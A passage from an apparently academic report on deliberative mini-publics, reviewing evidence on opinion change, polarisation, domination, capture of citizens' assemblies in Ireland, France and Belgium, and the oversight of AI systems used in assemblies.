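On 69 of the 71 questions in 2022, and 41 of the 44 in 2023, τ was lower among the deliberators than among the controls, meaning that their order had changed more. The typical difference was small, however. In 2022, the median τ was 0.296 for the controls and 0.248 for the deliberators. About 35 of every 100 pairs of controls swapped order between the surveys, compared with about 38 of every 100 pairs of deliberators. The 2023 figures were about 31 and 34. Deliberation therefore added two or three swapped pairs per hundred. Most of the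 reordering would have happened without it, because people's answers to survey questions are less stable than they appear in a single poll.

Changes in the spread of opinion are just as easy to misread. Among the 2022 controls, who only answered the survey twice, variance fell on 69 of the 71 questions. Among the deliberators, it fell on 43 and rose on 28. If an organiser surveys only the members of an assembly and reports that their opinions converged, the convergence may be an effect of answering the survey twice.

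Goyal and colleagues used a third event to study what might change people's opinions. Shaping Our Future was a 2021 online Deliberative Poll whose participants came mostly from American colleges. An LLM coded 6,232 statements from the poll's small groups for whether each one supported the proposal under discussion, gave examples, or added anything new.

Groups moved towards the side their discussions favoured. Each extra point of average support in the discussion, scored from 0 for opposition to 2 for support, was associated with a 1.6-point rise in the group's opinion on the 0-to-10 scale. The link was stronger where speakers justified what they said, and new ideas made no detectable difference. The researchers conclude that people take up well-reasoned arguments selectively.

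"Well-reasoned" overstates what the LLM measured. It was instructed to score justification by whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a moving story about one patient could score as well as a careful argument from hospital records. The finding fits a healthy process in which people respond to reasons, but it also fits one in which vivid cases sway them, which is how the chatbot with six true stories about pressured patients would work.

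The direction of cause is also uncertain, because someone who changed her mind while reading the briefing might then speak in favour of the proposal. Goyal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only people who had said nothing about the item, on average 28% of a group. These members could not have voiced their own change of mind in the discussion, yet their opinions also followed the talk in their group, by about 1.2 points for each point of support. This is better evidence of influence, but the study had no control group for this event, and something else about a group could have affected both its talk and its opinions.

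### Reading, listening and talking

Deliberation combines several activities, and an organiser who wants to protect members needs to know which of them changes minds. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer offered an early answer in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003). They studied a citizens' jury of twelve people in Far North Queensland, Australia, who considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through coastal rainforest. The jurors gave their views at the start, after they had visited the road and heard witnesses, and after they had discussed the matter as a group. Most of the change came before the group discussion, while the jurors were gathering information. Goodin and Niemeyer suggest that much deliberation happens in people's heads before formal discussion begins.

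An experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, supports the opposite conclusion. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned half the participants in a Deliberative Poll to discuss the regional airport first and the sharing of tax revenue between towns second. The other half discussed the topics in reverse order. Everyone had received briefing material on both topics, but halfway through, each group had discussed only one. Discussion had a substantial effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about before, and little effect on opinions about the airport, a familiar local dispute. Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or not at all.

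The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "information" meant a booklet to read at home in New Haven but several days of walking the road and watching and questioning witnesses in Queensland. The Queensland jurors did this alongside other jurors, and presumably also talked over lunch. They also knew they would soon have to explain themselves to one another, which gives people a reason to pay attention. The New Haven discussions included sessions with experts, so participants did more than talk to one another. Live contact with people and arguments seems to be what matters, whether or not one speaks, and the silent members of Shaping Our Future fit that interpretation. But the Queensland study had only twelve jurors and no control group, so it cannot settle the question.

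Reading on its own teaches people facts. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen American voters study a ballot measure and write a one-page guide to it for other voters. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, combined 13 experiments involving more than 10,000 voters who had not taken part in the reviews. Those who read the guide answered factual questions about the measure more accurately. The gain was fairly even across the population, though somewhat smaller for ethnic minorities and people in some income brackets. But knowing more doesn't necessarily change people's opinions.

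Members' satisfaction is also a poor guide to opinion change. *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes* (Knobloch and Gastil, 2022) compared fifteen of these reviews and found that members who thought the deliberation was good were also more satisfied and felt they had learned more. Their views of the deliberation were less closely linked to changes in their opinions. Praise for the process in an exit questionnaire therefore doesn't show what changed members' opinions.

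### When groups go to extremes

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known warning about group discussion. His "law of group polarization" holds that when people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they typically end up leaning further that way. For example, a group that mildly favours assisted dying would come to favour it more strongly.

One of the two main mechanisms he gives is a limited pool of arguments. If five members all lean towards legalisation, each probably knows several arguments for it and few against, and each knows slightly different ones. When they share these arguments, each member hears new reasons for her view and hardly any against it. It is rational for her to move further towards legalisation given what she has heard, but the group has heard a lopsided selection of arguments.

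The other is social comparison. A woman who rates legalisation at 7 may think of herself as a firm supporter, then discover that the others rate it 8 or 9. If she wants to remain a firm supporter in their eyes and her own, she has to move up, even if no one has given her a new argument.

David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested the idea in Colorado for *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited residents of Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and put them in ten groups of about six, each from a single city. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on a position. In private answers afterwards, the Boulder groups were more liberal than before and the Colorado Springs groups were mostly more conservative. Opinions within each group had also become more alike, so a measure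 of the spread within a Boulder group would have shown growing agreement but missed that the two cities had moved further apart.

America in One Room produced nearly the opposite result, so the law can't apply to discussion in general. Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberation and polarization*, reviewed 80 empirical studies to see when it does. Of the 67 that found an effect, 29 reported that discussion increased polarisation and 31 that it reduced it. The results differed sharply with the design:

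| Design of the discussion | Studies | Polarisation rose | Polarisation fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |

These figures count studies without weighting them by size or quality. They also can't isolate the effect of one feature, because researchers who use facilitators also tend to mix their groups and supply balanced information. A study's academic field mattered almost as much as its design. Polarisation fell in 59% of the political science studies and rose in 58% of the social psychology studies. The reviewers suggest that researchers in the two fields run different kinds of discussion, but also that they may prefer to publish the results they expect.

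Experiments by Finnish researchers are more telling because they kept groups like-minded but changed the rules of discussion. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) sorted people by their views on immigration and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. All the groups had facilitators, background information and rules for respectful discussion. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and people who opposed immigration became more tolerant even in like-minded groups.

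Every group in that experiment had rules. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund compared groups with and without rules in a smaller study, where participants discussed the position of the Swedish language in Finland (*Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?*, 2019). Like-minded groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but not when they had a facilitator and rules for discussion.

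The rules of a Deliberative Poll appear to work by blocking Sunstein's two mechanisms. Organisers assign people to groups at random and supply arguments for and against each proposal, and moderators make sure each group covers both sides, so members hear a wider range of arguments. Members also have less opportunity for social comparison, because nobody calls for a show of hands and they give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire. They can argue either side without announcing a verdict. The Colorado groups had neither protection, since their members were like-minded and had to look for a common position.

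No study has shown which of these rules matters most. The Finnish experiments tested them together, and the case for secret answers relies more on general research on conformity than on a direct test in mini-publics. An assembly that votes in public loses the protection of secrecy, however well it balances its evidence. Balance also helps only with arguments that somebody thought to include. Even a mixed group can have a limited pool of arguments if its members and the briefing overlook the same ones.

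### Who influences whom

A mixed group may still follow its most confident members. In Shaping Our Future, an automated moderator limited each turn to 45 seconds and displayed a queue of speakers, which should have helped quieter people. Men still spoke about 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, after adjusting for race and education. White participants spoke 22% longer than others on the first day and 27% longer on the second. People with a bachelor's degree or in postgraduate study also spoke longer than those still working towards a bachelor's degree. The least educated participants had nearly four times the odds of saying nothing on the first day, although those who spoke on the second day did so at length.

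People who speak more do not necessarily persuade others more. Researchers call it domination when a group's average opinion moves towards the view that its socially advantaged members held at the start. If advantage made no difference, this should happen about half the time by chance. In Shaping Our Future, groups moved towards the men's initial view in 55% of cases, towards white participants' view in 52%, and towards the view of people with more than an associate's degree in 48%. The figure for men is a little higher than expected by chance, but with eleven definitions of advantage tested, one or two are likely to stand out by luck.

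In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Robert Luskin and colleagues (2022) found much the same on a larger scale. Across 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 Deliberative Polls, groups showed no regular or strong tendency to become uniform, go to extremes or follow their advantaged members.

This is good evidence that educated men don't routinely decide the outcome of Deliberative Polls, but it is weaker evidence about any particular assembly. If the men win in half the groups and lose in the other half, the average looks fair, but a citizens' jury is a single group, with no other groups to balance its result. Counting only the direction of each shift also gives a tiny shift the same weight as a large one.

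In Shaping Our Future, the distance between a member's opinion and those of the most vocal quarter of her group affected her final opinion on only two of eight topics. She tended to move towards their views on one and away from them on the other. Less educated participants were more inclined than the rest to follow the vocal members on a wealth tax and a regional minimum wage, but moved away from their views on funding for a climate corps. These results show no consistent pattern of deference, though members may well defer on some subjects. For instance, a group might give a retired nurse's view on palliative sedation more weight than it should give anyone's view on the ethics of assisted dying.

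The rule for reaching a decision can change who speaks. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) had five-person groups decide how to redistribute income without a facilitator. Under majority rule, women who were outnumbered spoke for much less than an equal share of the time. Requiring unanimity narrowed the gap, presumably because the group then needed every member's consent. But unanimity also puts pressure on the last holdout to agree, so a rule that helps a shy member speak may also make it harder for her to stick to her own judgement.

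Silent members also need protection. In the groups that Goyal and colleagues studied, their opinions followed the discussion, an effect that an organiser who records only speaking time would miss. Facilitators can draw silent members in, but comparisons of facilitation styles show that much depends on how they do it.

### From policy opinions to values

Almost all of this evidence concerns policies. A policy opinion usually combines a value with beliefs about facts and a judgement about costs, so it can change when the value does not. Among Democrats in Dallas, support for a savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%. They worried about the expense of several such proposals, given the national debt, but they had not necessarily stopped caring about poor children. Values may also change while a vote stays the same. A member of an assembly on assisted dying might come to care much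 more about the fear of being a burden, yet vote as she had always intended to, with stricter safeguards.

So the large changes in Deliberative Polls aren't necessarily changes in values. Warmer feelings towards the other party are a little closer to a change in values, since they concern how people regard one another, but someone can like her opponents better without changing any of her principles.

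*Have a little faith in deliberation?* (2024) measured a more general outlook: populist attitudes, such as the belief that a corrupt elite stands against a good and united people. It surveyed members of a citizens' assembly on climate policy in the Dutch province of Gelderland at the start and end of their first day of small-group deliberation. The more populist members had become less populist by the end of the day. The analysis, based on 105 members, found no evidence that their view of the quality of the deliberation explained the change. Being invited and taken seriously may have mattered more. Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, which also complicated the Hong Kong chatbot study.

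The members who were sceptical about climate change became more populist that day. The assembly's task was to consider more far-reaching climate policies, and people who dislike where a process is heading often come to distrust it. Setting a task that assumes one answer can therefore entrench the views of members who doubt that answer.

Values might be harder to move than policy opinions because people have held them for longer and built more of their lives around them. They might also be easier to move in some respects, because an argument about dignity can be checked against fewer facts than one about the minimum wage. The Hong Kong experiment, in which a few minutes with a chatbot shifted moral ratings, suggests that people's judgements of particular cases, at least, can change quickly. No comparable study has followed deep moral commitments through a full mini-public with a control group,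 so the reassuring results on polarisation and domination are a probable guide at best to deliberation about moral questions.

### Undoing earlier manipulation

Campaigners, parties and advertisers have often influenced members' opinions for years before an assembly meets, and Niemeyer argues that deliberation can undo some of this influence. His main case is the Queensland jury, which he analysed again in *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (2004) and *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation* (2011).

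The Bloomfield Track had been a famous environmental battle. According to Niemeyer, both sides had practised symbolic politics, reducing a complicated question to a few emotive images. Supporters of the road spoke of an isolated community that needed access, while opponents spoke of silt from the road smothering the coral reef. At first, these images strongly influenced the jurors' preferences, even where they had little to do with what a juror cared about most. After the site visit and the witnesses, the jurors gave the symbols less weight and considered a wider range of concerns. Their choices between the road options also better matched the values and beliefs they expressed.

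On this account, deliberation reconnected the jurors' policy choices with values they already held, rather than giving them new ones. This resembles reflective equilibrium, and it partly explains what it means for an opinion to change for the better. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer and colleagues later developed the approach into the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how well citizens reason together.

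The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of small groups. Nobody ran a second Queensland jury with different witnesses, so the study can't show whether the jurors were freed from the campaigners' images or simply won over by the images in the hearing. A closer fit between values and choices doesn't settle this either, because a skilled advocate can offer people a coherent story that leaves out half the facts. The case does support the modest claim that when campaigners have relied on a few simple symbols, time with the details and with witnesses from more than one side can weaken those symbols' influence.

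### How long the changes last

Few researchers have checked whether deliberative changes last. Of the 80 studies that Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed, 71 reported effects measured immediately after the discussion. America in One Room is an exception, because Fishkin and colleagues repeated its 26 most divisive questions ten months later. They combined the answers into a single score from liberal to conservative and found that participants had moved most of the way back to where they had started. Relative to the comparison group, the long-term effect on participants' policy attitudes seemed to disappear.

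The pattern was different for voting intentions. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, a year after the weekend, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the comparison group. To check whether the Dallas weekend had attracted more people who would vote for Biden anyway, the researchers used the comparison group to build a statistical model predicting a person's vote from their 2019 characteristics, including their party and their opinion of both men. Participants with policy views towards the middle were still more likely to choose Biden than the model predicted.

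The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening". Ten months or more after the event, participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. This could explain why they would take more interest in an election, but it is less clear why it would favour one candidate by such a margin after the changes in policy opinion had faded. Differences the surveys did not record may account for some of the gap.

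Fishkin and colleagues argue that the fading does not undermine a Deliberative Poll's main purpose, which is to learn what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards people forget, return to their usual company and hear one-sided news. That argument is reasonable when the poll is meant to advise a government, but the fading means we can't judge whether a change was fair by whether it lasted. The views that chatbots shifted in the 2026 experiments had mostly reverted after five to ten months, and so had the views that people formed in Dallas with balanced briefings and time to argue. A member who no longer holds her assembly opinion a year later may have recovered from manipulation or forgotten the evidence that persuaded her.

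## Who controls a mini-public, and how it is captured

Knowing who was in a position to push members helps us judge whether they changed their views freely. The size of the change and how long it lasts don't show this. Much of the power to push members lies in decisions that other people make before the members meet and after they go home.

Researchers call a mini-public captured when an interested party, such as a sponsor, lobby or supplier, controls its process or result. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics* (Junius, 2025) defines capture more narrowly, as powerful factions intentionally influencing officeholders to shape public policy to the public's detriment. This definition leaves out a government that steers its own assembly. It also requires proof of intent, which is scarce, because a lobby can benefit from a recommendation without having influenced it. Junius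 therefore asked people involved in one Belgian mini-public where they saw opportunities for capture, rather than trying to count actual cases.

### Decisions outside the members' hands

| Decision | Who usually takes it | How an interested party could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | The government or parliament that commissions the mini-public | Ask only about options it can live with |
| Budget | The same body | Pay for too few days to reach the hard questions |
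| Recruitment | A polling firm or statistics office, on the organisers' instructions | Choose quotas, or word the invitation, to favour sympathisers |
| Agenda | An organising committee or secretariat | Leave no session for an unwelcome option |
| Chair | The head of government or the host institution | Appoint someone who shares its view |
| Contractor | The commissioning body or its secretariat | Hire a firm that depends on it for more work |
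| Use of the result | Government and parliament | Adopt the convenient proposals and claim the members' authority for them |

A remit can openly settle much of what a mini-public might otherwise debate. In 2019 the French Prime Minister asked the Citizens' Convention for Climate how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The target itself was not up for discussion. The time available for each topic matters almost as much. Earlier Canadian and Dutch assemblies had spent months on a single issue, the electoral system. The Irish government gave its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 eight topics for eight meetings, and *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) notes that this breadth reduced the depth of its work.

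### Ireland, where the Prime Minister picks the Chair

Since that convention, Ireland has held five citizens' assemblies. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians*, calls the model "inherently elite driven". The government commissions each assembly and the Prime Minister appoints its Chair and Secretary, although OECD guidelines call for an "arm's-length co-ordinating team". Civil servants whom Saintraint and Jane Suiter interviewed replied that they already run core public institutions, so running an assembly shouldn't be controversial. Hiring outsiders is also difficult because Ireland lacks specialist firms and using British contractors is politically sensitive.

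The Chair has wide discretion. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ní Shúilleabháin (2026) describes leading Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss in 2022 and 2023. No formal document set out her functions apart from parliament's terms of reference. An Irish Chair is the sole judge of proceedings, oversees the programme, drafts the proposed recommendations with the secretariat for members to revise, and has a casting vote if members tie. Ní Shúilleabháin never had to use that vote. She describes consulting members constantly, and she added a session on the rights of nature because they asked for one. But this is her own account, and a less scrupulous Chair would have had the same powers.

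In the best-documented case of political interest in an Irish assembly, an independent MP openly made putting abortion on the agenda a condition of supporting a minority government. Saintraint also traces the assembly's citizen-only membership to that bargain; the earlier convention had included politicians. This was agenda control through ordinary coalition politics, and it is not evidence that anyone then steered the members towards an answer. A government that fears an assembly's answer can also decline to convene one, because no Irish assembly can start without the governing parties.

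### France, where organisers framed the work

The Prime Minister named two think-tank figures, Thierry Pech and Laurence Tubiana, to co-chair the climate convention's governance committee. The co-chairs appointed 13 more people from think tanks, unions, business and universities, and two further seats rotated among the citizens. The committee set the agenda and procedures. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) followed the convention as accredited observers, although one of them also sat on the committee. In *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, they conclude that the committee had "significant framing effects" but left the citizens free to choose.

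The committee framed the subject by dividing it into housing, work, transport, food and consumption, and it assigned each citizen at random to one of these five groups. No group was clearly responsible for a measure that cut across all five.

The main evidence that the citizens decided freely is that they took the carbon tax off the agenda. A planned increase in the tax had set off the Yellow Vest protests, and some people suspected President Macron of calling the convention to win approval for the idea. The episode is weaker evidence about the rest of the programme, because every member knew that a carbon tax was politically explosive, and they had far less to go on for the 149 measures they did adopt. The technical advisers' estimates of how much each block of measures would cut emissions reached them only days before the final vote. The advisers rated each block on a scale from low to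 high and gave no figure for the combined effect.

*The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, published by Deliberative Democracy Digest, reports that a representative of the ecology ministry had 50 minutes in front of the whole convention, while a think tank that favoured shrinking the economy had five. This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't establish that anyone planned it. Planned or not, members were worse off for hearing only five minutes of the think tank's argument.

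Macron had promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", but afterwards he rejected three of them. LSE's *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* found that 20% of the recommendations had taken effect as written and another 51% in modified form, and that the government had preferred incentives to regulation. This shows that the government used the recommendations selectively, but not whether lobbying was the cause. Junius warns that officials sometimes depart from a recommendation because they have misunderstood it.

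### Firms that cannot afford to refuse

People who run mini-publics for a living give more direct evidence of interference. Lucy Parry and Nicole Curato interviewed 62 people across the field for a report on the risks to these bodies, which Curato summarises in *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*. Some interviewees had felt compelled to take on projects with narrow remits, too little time or predetermined outcomes, because turning them down could have endangered their organisation's finances. Interviewees also said that commissioning bodies had restricted the choice of experts and the information members received.

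This is first-hand evidence from people who had little to gain by admitting what happened. But the summary doesn't name the assemblies or count the cases, so a government can't use it to estimate how often this happens. It does suggest examining contractors' dependence on their clients. A contractor who needs repeated public contracts may anticipate what the client wants, without any written instruction for anyone to find.

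Junius lists kickbacks, promised favours and threats as ways to corrupt a mini-public's experts, but notes that researchers have not seen any of these happen in practice. The most likely reason is that most mini-publics only advise, so few are worth bribing. Their record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a mini-public that could make law.

### What the lottery protects, and what it leaves open

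Selection by lot makes assembly members harder to bribe or lobby. A lobbyist can build a relationship with a member of parliament over twenty years and contribute to her campaigns. Nobody can do this with an assembly member before the draw, because nobody knows who will be chosen, and afterwards she has no campaign to fund or political career to protect. Power is also spread more evenly, because each assembly member brings only one vote, while a party leader in parliament may bring fifty.

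How much that last point helps depends on the margin and the voting rule. If 100 members are split 55 to 45, an outsider who knows their names needs to win over only six of the majority to reverse the result. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium that Junius studied, a recommendation needs a consensus or a four-fifths majority. That makes it hard for an outsider to secure a recommendation but easier to block one, since 11 opponents in an assembly of 50 are enough.

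Critics add that members have less reason to resist temptation because they never face re-election and few voters know their names. Junius cites research on US state legislatures in which shorter term limits shifted power from legislators towards organised interests. The Belgian members he interviewed were relaxed about the danger, and one thought that honest members would balance out any corrupt ones. Ostbelgien can exclude a member for a conflict of interest but has never done so.

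The French convention shows how exposed members can be to outside influence. It withheld their surnames by default but let them go public, and organisers encouraged them to meet businesses, unions and politicians between sessions. The committee later closed the small groups and the drafting to outsiders to keep them from influencing the text.

People chosen by lottery can also decline the invitation. The French organisers generated 300,000 random telephone numbers, reached 11,400 people and selected 190 of those willing to take part. They set quotas for traits such as age, education and region, but not for attitudes to climate change, and the people who came were more worried about the environment than the public was. A quota for attitudes, like the English jury's, would have corrected that difference but not less obvious ones.

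An Austrian experiment measured one of those. In 2023 the government organised one-day assemblies in all nine provinces on the lessons of the pandemic, and the national statistics office invited 14,999 people. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, in *Representative Personalities*, randomly assigned each person one of three invitation letters. The standard letter asked for ideas and solutions, another asked for experiences and problems, and the third promised a voice to people who had rarely been heard.

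The "voice" letter raised acceptances by about 17% compared with the standard one, at no extra cost, but it did not make the assemblies representative. Participants rated how far they felt in control of their own lives on a scale from 1 to 5, and averaged 3.95, compared with 3.50 in a survey of the public. Those who had received the "voice" letter scored slightly lower than those who had received the standard letter, but still higher than the public. Part of the gap may reflect age, because the survey aimed at people under 60 and the assemblies included people up to 89. The difference could still matter on a question like assisted dying, because people who feel in control of their lives may think differently about dependence from people who don't. The usual quotas would not account for it.

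Invitees who had finished upper secondary school had more than twice the odds of accepting compared with those who had not. The draft paper also reports that the "voice" letter discouraged less educated people from accepting. That result is unreliable because the statistical model omits the overall difference in acceptance between education groups, and so mixes that difference with the effect of the letter.

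The "experience" letter is the most relevant to capture because it drew in people whom the pandemic had hit harder, physically and mentally. The team looked at seven kinds of hardship, so one or two of these differences may be chance. But if the effect is real, an organiser could tilt an assembly on assisted dying by inviting people to share their experience of a relative's painful death, even with a random draw and a letter that looked considerate.

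### Politicians as members

Of the 100 members of the Irish Constitutional Convention, 66 were citizens chosen by lot, 33 were politicians, and one was an independent Chair. The government included politicians because of what had happened in British Columbia and Ontario, where citizens-only assemblies had proposed new electoral systems. The parties had played no part in that work, so they stayed silent during the referendums that followed and let the proposals fail. The Irish convention's recommendation on same-sex marriage led to a successful referendum in 2015.

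Farrell and colleagues found little sign that the politicians, as practised speakers, took over discussion at the tables. In surveys over eight weekends, citizens agreed that some participants tended to dominate in 14% of their responses, and politicians in 9% of theirs. Note-takers recorded 560 contributions by citizens and 356 by politicians. The paper presents the resulting shares, 61% and 39%, as figures per head, but they are shares of the total. There were half as many politicians as citizens, so politicians spoke about 27% more often per head, assuming everyone attended. That is a moderate imbalance, though the counts don't show how long anyone spoke.

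Most of the nine citizens interviewed were content with the politicians. A few mentioned subtler forms of influence, such as politicians advising the note-taker on how to summarise the discussion. A survey question about domination would probably miss this, although such advice may affect the result more than an extra speech would.

Politicians also selected themselves to some extent, since their parties asked for volunteers or held internal votes. Those who joined were somewhat more liberal than other members of parliament, but the comparison is based on 16 people and the difference could easily be due to chance.

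Electoral reform gives more reason for concern because the politicians' own seats were at stake. They were more opposed to change than the citizens were, and over the weekend 25% of the members who had favoured reform turned against it, while 18% of its opponents moved the other way. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the politicians influenced the outcome. They may be right, but politicians also know a lot about electoral systems, and the citizens may have heard sound arguments. The convention had no citizens-only group for comparison. A 2015 British experiment did, and citizens who sat with politicians were more likely to report domination. But that experiment lasted only two weekends, so its members had less time to get used to one another than the convention's did.

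The Irish rules probably helped. Members voted by secret ballot, which stopped parties from checking how their own people voted, and trained facilitators led the table discussions. An assembly that needs politicians' support could let them give evidence or receive the report without giving them votes. If politicians do sit as members, it seems wise to keep them out of discussions about their own jobs.

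### Safeguards and what they cost

Ostbelgien has gone furthest in splitting up control. Since 2019 it has had a Citizens' Council of 24 former assembly members, drawn by lot. The council sets each new assembly's question and appoints experts and facilitators. The council and parliament both oversee the civil servants of the Permanent Secretariat. The designers told Junius that they gave the council control of the agenda to prevent interference from above.

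His 17 interviews show how the arrangement works in practice. Council members have jobs and families, and they meet once a month for a small fee. The secretariat draws up the list of experts, and the council has always adopted it. The council also handed over the task of checking what became of its recommendations. One member admitted that if the secretariat manipulated the choice of experts or facilitators, it would be very hard to find out, though nobody accused it of doing so. Power went to the secretariat because its staff had the time to use it, and a lobby would know to target them.

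Split oversight worked at least once. Participants and academic observers complained that the assembly's only facilitator was "too steering and insufficiently neutral", and he was replaced after a meeting with all sides. His critics treated the problem as a poor fit with the group, and no evidence suggests that anyone had paid him to steer. But several separate groups were watching him, and they had somewhere to complain. This kind of oversight takes up members' time, so a council that did its own work would need proper pay and probably its own staff.

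Supervision in France had a different drawback, as members may not know which of the many bodies made a decision or whom to blame for it. Three guarantors reported on the fairness of the process after each session, alongside the governance committee and separate groups of legal and technical experts. *Citizen’s Climate Convention*, published by co-chair Pech's think tank, Terra Nova, recommends that governance be plural and make its decisions independently of whoever commissions the assembly.

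Written rules are cheaper and give members something to appeal to, but few exist. Parry, Curato and Dryzek report in *Governance of Deliberative Mini-Publics* that the field has no generally accepted standards and that people in it disagree about whether it should have them. The objection is that fixed rules make it harder for organisers to adapt. In Ireland, loose arrangements let civil servants bring the selection lottery in-house and start paying members. The same arrangements would also have let someone else make the process worse, so a sensible compromise may be to publish each assembly's rules in advance and require a public explanation for any change.

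Letting members change the agenda is the most direct check on a slanted remit. The Irish convention chose two extra topics, parliamentary reform and economic, social and cultural rights, and the French convention asked for a seventh session and got it. Such changes take time away from the original question or increase costs. The French budget grew from €4.5 million to €6.7 million, though strikes and the pandemic had also disrupted the timetable. A few determined members can also capture the agenda by pushing their own cause while the others are tired.

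Rotation keeps any one person from gradually taking control. Irish organisers changed the membership of each table every weekend so that nobody got used to a particular dynamic, as IACL-AIDC Blog's *Symposium* (2018) explains. But people then have to build trust again with new neighbours. On governing bodies, rotation can backfire. The two citizens on the French committee changed between sessions, while the 13 appointees and their co-chairs stayed. Citizens who leave just after learning how the committee works are poorly placed to counter members who have been there since the start.

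Independent evaluation is only useful if someone can act on it in time. In Ireland, two academics surveyed members after each weekend and sent reports to the secretariat, which could correct problems but was also one of the bodies that needed watching. In France, the observers promised not to release preliminary results during the convention. This protected members from outside commentary, but the public would have learned of any abuse late. Members also tire of being surveyed. The French researchers planned questionnaires for every session, but response rates fell sharply after the second.

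### Whoever supplies the AI joins the organisers

When an assembly uses an AI system, the people who choose the model, the people who write its instructions and the company that supplies it also become organisers, though they may never attend. For example, someone might instruct a chatbot at an assembly on assisted dying to keep its answers "within the remit". If the chatbot then declines to discuss hospice funding, the instruction has narrowed the agenda, and members may mistake the refusal for a technical limit.

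The supplier can change the process without meaning to. The large British study found that post-training can make a model more persuasive, so if a supplier updates its model between the third and fourth weekends, members could face a more persuasive system that no organiser chose. Some suppliers also have a stake in the topic. Meta was a partner in Deliberative Polls on virtual worlds and on generative AI, and it sells products in both fields. This conflict of interest is a reason for scrutiny, but it isn't evidence of interference.

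*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg 2026, Carnegie Endowment) argues that public bodies are not equipped to provide that scrutiny. Parliaments and local governments have few technical staff, so they write loose specifications that suppliers interpret generously. Contracts contain accountability clauses that nobody can enforce, and officials routinely waive their audit rights or use them badly. AI for deliberation has no established standard, unlike election technology, which has international monitoring norms. Once an assembly depends on one company's platform, that company can change the terms or withdraw the product.

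Weinberg gives no count of contracts or waived audits to support this analysis. It is still plausible, and it weakens the Irish civil servants' defence of their own role. They can reasonably say that they know how to book speakers and run a fair meeting, but few could say that they know how to inspect a language model. Weinberg's remedies include certification, publicly governed open-source platforms, and audits that a supplier must pass before its contract is renewed. These require skilled staff, whom governments struggle to hire and keep on public pay.

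*From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) proposes giving some of the control to the members. The usual safeguard, a "human in the loop", is one operator who supervises an automated system and steps in when it fails. A single operator can't represent people who disagree about values, and usually has no power to question what the system is for. In the paper's alternative, "democracy in the loop", a mini-public oversees the AI, argues about how it behaves and has it adjusted. The designers add "meaningful frictions", points where the system slows people down and makes them think about what it is doing.

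The team tried this in four workshops in 2024, in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin, each with 12 to about 30 people. Participants discussed how the EU should handle AI's effect on jobs, with help from a chatbot built on GPT-4. They could question it only as a group. They had to agree on a prompt, a facilitator typed it in, and everyone read the answer together. Participants could see the chatbot's 30 sources and choose among them. They also took a quiz that sorted them into types such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", and could see that the type affected how the chatbot framed its answers.

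Many objected that the types were crude and polarising. Users of an ordinary chatbot can't make this objection because they don't know they have been sorted. The Kraków group distrusted government documents as sources, while the Madrid group was wary of the news media. Agreeing on a prompt made people discuss what they wanted to know.

These are encouraging observations from small events that lasted between two and a half and five hours. The evidence is field notes and conversations with facilitators, and there was no comparison group. Most participants were policy professionals, economics students or technology workers, who may be readier than most people to argue with a machine. None of the workshops was a real mini-public with a decision at stake.

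Ohren and colleagues concede that participants can't redesign everything, including where the frictions go. A group that chooses among 30 documents is still choosing from someone else's list, and so is the Citizens' Council in Ostbelgien when it chooses its experts. Members would have more power if they could switch the system off and had their own technical help. An engineer could work for them, much as the two "Jury Friends" did for the English jury. For this to work, the organisers would need to secure access to the model's instructions and update history before signing the contract.

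## Experts, briefing material and AI as sources of information

No assembly has time to read everything written about a subject such as palliative care, so someone has to choose the documents. Members usually learn from a briefing book, from witnesses who speak and answer questions, and from whoever checks the facts that come up along the way, and at each stage someone decides what to leave out.

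The Deliberative Poll on generative AI that Stanford researchers ran with Meta followed a common sequence. The briefing material gave arguments for and against 38 policy proposals (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). Participants discussed the proposals in small groups and agreed on questions, which experts then answered in front of everyone. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material and supplied many of the experts. Using one committee for both tasks saves work, but it made arguments the committee overlooked in the briefing less likely to come up in the answers.

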